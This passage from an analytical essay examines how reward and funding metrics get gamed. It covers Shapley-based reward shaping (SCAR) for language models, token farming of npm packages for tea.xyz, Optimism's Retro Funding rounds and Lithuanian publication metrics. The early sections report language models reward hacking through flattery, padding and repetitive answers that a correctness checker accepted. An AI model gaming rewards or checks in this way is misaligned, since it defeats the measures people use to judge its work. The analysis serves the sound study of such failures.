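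Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR doesn't change which policy is best, since it leaves each answer's total reward unchanged. They describe it as potential-based shaping, but a potential depends only on the text so far, while a phrase's Shapley value also depends on the text that follows. The difference matters because standard training algorithms, including the one they used, score each choice by the rewards that come after it.

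Suppose a model has written one sentence and can choose between two continuations. The first continuation makes the pair worth 10, though neither sentence is worth anything alone. The second is worth 6, both alone and with the opening sentence. The continuation's Shapley value is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second, so training would favour the worse answer. The other 5 units in the first case go to the opening sentence, which the model wrote before choosing. In two of the three tasks, Cao and colleagues gave a fifth of the reward at the end of the answer, which would give the two continuations equal rewards in this example. Their results suggest that such cases didn't do much harm in practice, but budget balance alone doesn't rule them out.

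### Errors in the reward being divided

The Shapley values add up to the reward for the whole answer, so a model can't raise their total by adding phrases that leave that reward unchanged. But if the reward model overvalues long answers, padding raises the reward and therefore the total of the Shapley values.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 to any text that contains a certain flattering phrase. The phrase gets exactly 1 for its flattery, by the same linearity argument that gave the tutors credit for six worthless passes. With one reward at the end, training would have to compare many answers to link the flattery to the higher reward. SCAR places the reward on the phrase itself, so the model may learn to flatter sooner. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, excessive length and formatting among the surface features that training can exaggerate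 in this way.

SCAR's higher scores come from the same reward models it optimised. The reward model for summaries agreed with people's preferences only about 74 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues found that optimising a reward model too hard eventually makes answers worse. A method that learns faster may reach that point sooner. The AI judges, a more independent check, favoured SCAR by smaller margins.

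Even checking final answers against known solutions doesn't remove the problem. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined such checks with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding repetitive answers, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

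## Evidence from open-source funding and research evaluation

It is hard to reward open-source authors according to their contributions. They give their software away, so there are no sales to count, and most programs rely on code by many other people. Two cryptocurrency projects, tea.xyz and Optimism, have tried to measure each author's contribution and pay for it. Governments have a similar problem with research, and Lithuania's government has tied university funding to publication counts. None of the three programmes was an experiment, so it is easier to see how people responded than how much harm their responses did.

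### The flood of packages at tea.xyz

A *package* is a reusable piece of code that lists any other packages it needs to run as *dependencies*. tea.xyz set out to reward authors according to how much other software relied on their packages. In Blockworks' *Tea Protocol Token Transparency Filing*, tea.xyz explains that it analyses these lists to give each project a score, teaRank, meant to reflect its importance. Authors linked a package to a cryptocurrency wallet by adding a small file called tea.yaml.

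A simplified version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links, shows why such scores are easy to inflate, though tea's own formula may differ. In the simplified version, every package gets 0.15 points for existing, plus 85 per cent of the score of each package that depends on it, or a share of that if the dependent package has several dependencies.

| Package | Score |
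|---|---|
| One that nothing depends on | 0.15 |
| One that ten real applications depend on | 1.43 |
| One that 100 fake packages depend on | 12.9 |
| Each of 100 fake packages that depend on one another in a ring | 1 |

The fake packages in the third line make a worthless package look nine times as important as a useful one. The ring is even more effective, scoring 100 points in total, compared with 15 for 100 packages without links.

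People soon did something like this on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, the security company Sonatype reported about 15,000 such packages in April 2024, and Amazon's researchers had found over 150,000 by 12 November 2025. The packages had little or no original code, and many depended on one another in circles. One of the resulting security records, OSV's *Malicious code in tealove-nokire26 (npm)* (2025), describes scripts that generated and published more packages under random names.

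Different companies made these two counts by different methods, so they don't show that the farming grew tenfold. *What happened to tea* (2026) cites an estimate from August 2024 that about 70 per cent of the roughly 890,000 packages published on npm in the previous six months were tea spam. That would be more than 600,000 packages, four times what Amazon found over a year later. Amazon called the packages self-replicating, and some reporters called them a worm. Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, replied that this was the same spam his company, Socket, had been tracking for nearly two years. Amazon and Socket both sell tools that detect bad packages, so both had some commercial interest in the story, but they agree that people published very large numbers of fake packages to collect tea's rewards.

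It is less clear how much anyone earned. The farmers were apparently working in the hope of being paid later, since tea had not yet launched its token. Much of the burden fell on the registries, which had to store and remove the packages, and on programmers looking for real code.

The registries responded first. RubyGems, which hosts packages for the Ruby language, tightened its limits on publishing and blocked the accounts responsible. Amazon reported its finds to the Open Source Security Foundation, which usually gave each package an identifier within half an hour so that others could block it. tea halted rewards in November 2025. Development had slowed by then. *What happened to tea* reports that the main developer of tea's dependency dataset stopped contributing in August and that the dataset was last updated in September.

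The project nevertheless launched its token later. Its filing still describes teaRank as a measure based on dependencies, but registering a package on the network now requires a fee, and token holders can influence the ranking by staking tokens on packages they support. The fee deters fake packages only if it exceeds what each one can earn. Staking may let people with enough money raise their own packages' scores without creating fake ones.

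In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is a normal cobra effect. Before the rewards, dependency lists were a fair guide to importance because nobody gained by listing a package they didn't need. A better defence would be to make false links worthless or expensive. In the simplified formula, giving the starting 0.15 points only to projects that somebody has checked would reduce every fake package in the table to zero, because a ring of packages with no points has none to pass round. *Deep Funding*, a proposal for dividing money among the projects that Ethereum's software depends on, would require anyone who adds a link to post a bond that they can lose.

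The Shapley value would have solved the problem only if tea had measured the right total. Fake packages add nothing to the usefulness of any group of packages, so if $v$ measured usefulness, the null player requirement would give them no credit. But suppose $v$ counts working packages, and a farmer publishes one package and 100 others that need it. The first package gets 1 point for itself and half a point for each of the others, or 51 points, and the others get half a point each. The farmer owns all of them and collects 101 points.

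### Optimism's votes on projects

Optimism is a blockchain network built on top of another, Ethereum. Its governing community reserved 850 million OP tokens for Retro Funding, a programme that pays projects for what they have already contributed. Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* gives the programme's principle as "impact = profit", meaning that a project should be rewarded for the good it does the network. Because payment comes afterwards, the funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism’s Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount allocated in four rounds at over \$100 million.

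In the third round, in late 2023, 145 voters called badgeholders judged 643 applicants. Each badgeholder proposed an amount for each project they reviewed. A project received the median of these amounts if at least 17 badgeholders voted on it.

Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports that the awards didn't reflect large differences in impact. A project in the top 1 per cent received about 300,000 OP, compared with 45,000 OP for the median project. Small teams also received more per person. Protocol Guild, which represents over 100 full-time contributors to Ethereum, received the largest award, 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 OP per contributor. The 112 people who applied as individuals received about 15,000 OP each.

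Applicants gamed the process rather than a formula. Reviewers rejected 967 of 1,594 applications, compared with 2 in the previous round. Optimism thinks many came from people who had just seen it give away tokens and hoped for more. Applicants also chose which figures to report about themselves, and one voter complained that a project had listed the money it had received but not the tokens it was due later. The minimum of 17 votes made lobbying worthwhile. In a small, unrepresentative poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each from applicants.

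The median was itself a countermeasure against gaming. The second round had used the average, which a single voter can raise by proposing an enormous sum. A group can raise a median only by changing many people's votes. But the median also does not reflect how strongly a minority of experts favours a project, which probably contributed to the flat awards.

### Votes on metrics

In the fourth round, in 2024, badgeholders chose among 16 measures of network activity, such as transactions and fees, and set the weight of each. A formula then divided 10 million OP among projects that run programs on the network. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that the top fifth of applicants received about 70 per cent of the money, and the median project received 13,000 OP. Voting took about 2 hours per person instead of 16. Of the badgeholders who answered a survey, 71 per cent thought the new method measured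 impact more accurately, although the survey can't show whether they were right.

The measures could also be gamed by creating many addresses on a blockchain, which anyone can do. So 10 of the 16 measures counted only "trusted users", whose past activity suggested that they were real people. Some voters thought this still let in bots, and others thought it left out many genuine users. Some applications give each customer a new address with no history, and most of their customers failed the test.

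Voters could multiply the awards of open-source projects, and did so on 80 per cent of ballots. Projects qualified if their public code carried an open-source licence, but nobody checked that this was the code they ran. An audit of the 94 projects that qualified found 20 problems. Thirteen projects had files with conflicting licences, five gave no way to compare their public code with the code they ran, and two had not published all their code. The audit doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat.

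Four of the measures used a logarithmic scale, which many voters seem not to have understood. In Optimism's example, a project with 1,000 transactions would get half as much as one with 10,000. That is right if the scale starts at 100 transactions, but if it starts at 1, the smaller project gets three quarters as much. A logarithmic scale also rewards splitting one project into several. If the scale starts at 1, a project with 10,000 transactions scores 4, while two projects with 5,000 each score 3.7 apiece, or 7.4 together.

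### Flat awards and split projects

Flat awards have the same weakness. In its fifth round, Optimism returned to voting on projects, sorted voters by expertise and assigned each voter a single category of 20 to 30 projects. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, by an analyst called Carl, reports that the awards were very flat, which gave teams a reason to divide their work among several applications.

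When a reader asked why, Carl explained that many voters like to give 1 or 2 per cent of the money to everybody who has had some impact. A small project therefore gets a median of 1 to 2 per cent. A large project gets many votes of the same size and a few above 10 per cent. Those few barely move the median, so it gets perhaps 3 to 5 per cent. If the large project applied as five small ones, it could expect 5 to 10 per cent in total.

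Carl was writing from memory and describing an incentive, and he had not caught anyone acting on it. But splitting a project increases its total award under any rule where awards rise more slowly than contributions. One countermeasure is to let only the experts vote, since about 80 per cent of those surveyed afterwards preferred the experts' allocations to the non-experts'. This improves the judgements but doesn't remove the reward for splitting unless the experts also give much more to much larger projects.

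A Shapley-type rule could have helped here. If a project's five parts are useful independently of one another and of everyone else's work, their Shapley values add up to the value of the whole, so the team gains nothing by applying five times. But splitting still raises the team's share if the parts are useless without one another and without somebody else's software. A payer would also need to know what each group of projects would have achieved on its own, and Optimism's voters found it hard enough to judge projects one at a time. Carl concluded that people are good at saying which of two things is more valuable but bad at saying by how much.

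### Votes on algorithms

In 2025, Optimism moved from annual rounds to monthly payments. Badgeholders now voted on complete formulas, called evaluation algorithms, instead of judging projects or weighting measures. The formulas were for two programmes, one for developer tools and the other for applications. *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025* gives the budget of each programme as up to 8 million OP.

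Carl, in *Retro Funding S7*, set out three candidates for the second programme. All of them used the value of the assets held in an application, the number of transactions, the fees paid and the number of users. They differed mainly in how they compared one month with the previous one:

- *Adoption* is this month's figure.
- *Growth* is the increase since last month, or zero if there was a decrease.
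- *Retention* is the lower of the two months' figures.

"Superscale" gave most weight to adoption, "Acceleratooor" to growth and "Goldilocks" to retention. Suppose one application has 100 transactions every month and another alternates between 50 and 150. They compare as follows over two months.

| | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady application | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Alternating application | 200 | 100 | 100 |

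Since growth never falls below zero, the alternating application earns credit for the same 100 transactions each time they return, just as the robot collected rewards by moving back and forth in front of its charging dock. The alternating application will score higher than the steady one if the formula gives growth more weight than retention, and lower if it gives growth less. Optimism's formulas also rescaled each figure, which would change the exact amounts. Optimism adopted Goldilocks, which won the vote and should have been less vulnerable to this tactic than Acceleratooor. It isn't known whether anyone tried the tactic.

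### Public formulas and a plan for secrecy

Optimism's *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process* said that the weights in the formulas would stay private until the end of the season to prevent gaming, while the data, measures and results would be public. But Open Source Observer, the data organisation that built the algorithms and where Carl worked, published their configurations, including the weights, in a public repository, so the programme is poor evidence on whether secrecy works. The plan to hide the weights also conflicted with holding a vote, since people can't sensibly choose among formulas they can't see, and with developers' wish to know what would earn them money.

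Optimism had two other safeguards. Open Source Observer could revise the formula every month, and it could suspend the formula if the median project's results changed sharply. The second safeguard would detect gaming by many projects at once, but not by a few.

The best-documented dispute concerned applications that did very little. In a forum discussion called *Retro Funding*, participants debated whether to keep paying for memecoins (tokens created as jokes) and for applications that let people post "gm" (good morning) on the blockchain. One critic estimated that an application called Tap to GM was receiving about 25,000 OP a month, and compared this with nearly six months' pay for an expert grant reviewer. The person who opened the discussion also listed arguments for paying, including that heavy use showed people wanted these applications and that newcomers might go on to more complex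 ones.

Nobody in the discussion showed that the activity was fake, so this may not be gaming. If people enjoy posting "gm", the measure was an imperfect guide to value from the start, and the formula selected an application whose score overstated its value. If developers built such applications to collect OP, it was a cobra effect. Some users may also have been hoping that other projects would later reward active addresses with free tokens. In that case, people's responses to those projects' proxies made this programme's proxy less accurate.

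One participant noted that faking activity is profitable when the rewards exceed the fees it generates. A developer can then pay for transactions with their own application and profit from each one. Whoever pays the rewards can prevent this by keeping the reward per transaction below its cost, but only if they know how much of the reward each transaction earns.

Counting users again required a way to tell whether accounts belonged to different people. The formula counted accounts on Farcaster, a social network, because each cost about \$7 while a blockchain address was free. Critics replied that Farcaster's users weren't typical, and that Optimism had already made the measure unreliable by requiring Farcaster accounts for other purposes. One organisation said it had created an account only to get an identifier and had never used it again.

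The formula for developer tools had a stronger defence against fake packages, one that tea lacked. Carl explained that it started from activity by applications on the network and passed credit back to the tools they used. Publishing useless packages would therefore not raise a score, because no application with real activity would depend on them. This defence works only if the applications' own figures are hard to inflate, and the dispute about "gm" concerned those figures.

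A Shapley-type rule might have helped with shared transactions, though it wouldn't have settled whether posting "gm" is valuable. A transaction often passes through several projects' programs, and the formula counted it in full for each project. A project could therefore gain by getting its program included in other people's transactions, even where it added nothing, without lowering the other projects' counts. Under the Shapley value, projects that were all necessary would divide the credit for the transaction, and an unnecessary program would get none. Projects would then have a reason to object when unnecessary programs were included, but they might also split their own programs among several names to claim a larger share.

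### Why the programme stopped

Optimism's badgeholders voted on algorithms for only one season. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* explains that the choices were too abstract, and that many badgeholders picked whichever formula favoured the projects they liked. This brought back much of the problem Optimism had tried to avoid by ending votes on projects. In the next season, Open Source Observer was to maintain the formulas while citizens voted only on budgets and scope.

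On 8 January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would not run for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) adds that Seasons 9 and 10 will have no Retro Funding, and that the Optimism Foundation will propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP still reserved for it. A comment below *Season 9 Governance Fund Missions* says that the programme had already been closed for six months, which suggests that the plans for Season 8 were mostly not carried out.

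Optimism said it paused the programme because of a new focus on business customers and its own software. It didn't mention gaming, so the pause isn't evidence that gaming made the programme fail. A year earlier, Optimism had also conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence that the rewards had caused significant growth. It had paid for activity that had already happened and had no comparison group to show what projects would have done unpaid.

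### Payments that never fall below zero

During the 2025 season, one voter opposed the programme for applications, writing in *Season 7* that it would reward all activity regardless of purpose, with no human review to guard against harm to others. Optimism could decline to pay a harmful project but could not charge the project for the harm.

This limit matters more if investors can bet on future rewards. An *impact certificate* is a tradable claim to the credit for a project. Somebody who wants to do good but has no money can sell certificates to investors, who hope that a funder will later buy them at a price that reflects what the project achieved. Critics of the idea point out that a certificate's price can't be negative. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 30 units of harm:

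| | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Payment | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The project does harm on average, but an investor who doesn't mind risk would value its certificates at 5, more than those of a safe project certain to do 4 units of good. If investors back ten of these risky projects and half fail, the funder pays 50 for the five that succeeded, though the ten together did 100 units of harm. The funder need not have made any mistake, since each project it paid for did 10 units of good.

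This is an adversarial failure. The payment is a proxy that matches the goal exactly above zero but does not track it below zero. The failure doesn't require bad intentions, because an optimistic founder may believe the risk is small, and investors have no financial reason to correct them.

Funders could respond by paying according to what a project might reasonably have been expected to achieve when it began. The gamble would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, and investors who foresaw this would not back it. But this gives up much of the advantage of paying afterwards, because the funder has to reconstruct a forecast after learning the outcome, and a success tends to look less risky in hindsight than it was.

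Another option is to require a bond. If the project's backers lose $B$ when it does harm, their expected gain is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - B)$, so any bond above 10 makes this gamble unprofitable. Making the backers pay for all of the possible harm would take a bond of 30. Bonds are easiest to require for small, checkable matters, such as whether one package depends on another. For a project that could do serious harm, few charities could afford a large enough bond, and someone would still have to prove that the harm occurred and who caused it.

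Funders could also subtract an organisation's failures from its successes. If payments cannot fall below zero, an organisation with one success worth 10 and one failure worth −30 would receive nothing. But if it ran the two projects under separate names, it would receive 10 for the first and lose nothing on the second. The limit at zero gives organisations another reason to split their projects, so subtracting failures works only if funders know who owns each project.

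Defenders can fairly add that ordinary companies also have limited liability, since shareholders never lose more than they invested. Companies take excessive risks for this reason, but they can face lawsuits, regulators and fines. A market in impact certificates could rely on the same laws where they apply, and could exclude whole categories of dangerous projects, although exclusion works badly for dangers that people don't recognise in advance.

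Switching to the Shapley value would not help, because it can be negative. A contributor who does 30 units of harm, independently of everyone else, has a Shapley value of −30. If the funder can't collect the 30, the contributor gets zero, and the payments no longer add up to the total.

### Lithuania's research funding

The people who respond to a measure sometimes also help design it. Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback* summarises a study of how Lithuania funded research between 2005 and 2022, based on policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews.

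Like many European countries, Lithuania tied funding to publications in journals listed in international databases such as Web of Science. The goal was better research, and a listing served as a sign of international quality. From 2009, some Lithuanian universities obtained listings for their own journals. Articles in these journals then counted as international output, even though a Lithuanian university had published them.

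Policymakers responded by setting stricter numerical thresholds and later added a list of suspended journals whose articles would not count. Universities then offered bonuses for articles in foreign journals from the top half of the rankings, and researchers moved to new journals. This last response isn't necessarily gaming, because policymakers may well have wanted researchers to publish in highly ranked foreign journals. According to the study, researchers became better at meeting each new rule than at improving their research.

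The study attributes much of this to a small group of senior academics who were researchers, evaluators and policymakers at once. They had helped write the rules, so they knew what would be rewarded, and the study argues that they shaped the criteria to their own advantage. The four Goodhart classes depend on a distinction between regulator and agent that hardly exists here. The failure is adversarial when a university gets its journal listed to earn more funding, but people who define "international" and benefit from the definition are changing the metric itself, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as a causal failure.

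The evidence shows a plausible sequence of rules and responses, but the summary doesn't report how many articles moved to the newly listed journals, how much funding they brought in or whether the quality of research fell. The study suggests that larger systems suffer less because their policymakers and researchers are further apart, but it covers only one small country, so this remains a hypothesis. According to the summary, governments keep such measures despite their faults because officials have to justify how they spend public money, and a count of publications looks fairer and is easier to defend than somebody's judgement.

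Stricter journal rankings can also shift gaming from publications to citations, since these rankings usually depend on how often other articles cite a journal. Like the dependencies that tea counted, citations take almost no effort to add. If ten researchers each write one article a year and agree to cite all the others' latest work, each gains nine citations a year without any change in the research. Discounting citations within the group would counter this, but would also penalise a small field whose members cite one another because nobody else works on the subject.

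A Shapley-type rule could improve only how credit is divided among an article's authors. If every author gets full credit, three researchers can add a friend's name without losing any credit. If they share the credit equally, they each lose a quarter of their share by adding the friend. With accurate information about who did what, the Shapley value would give the friend nothing. But the article lists the friend as an author, and only the researchers who added the name know that the friend did no work. The rule also would not affect which journals count, which was the main dispute in Lithuania.
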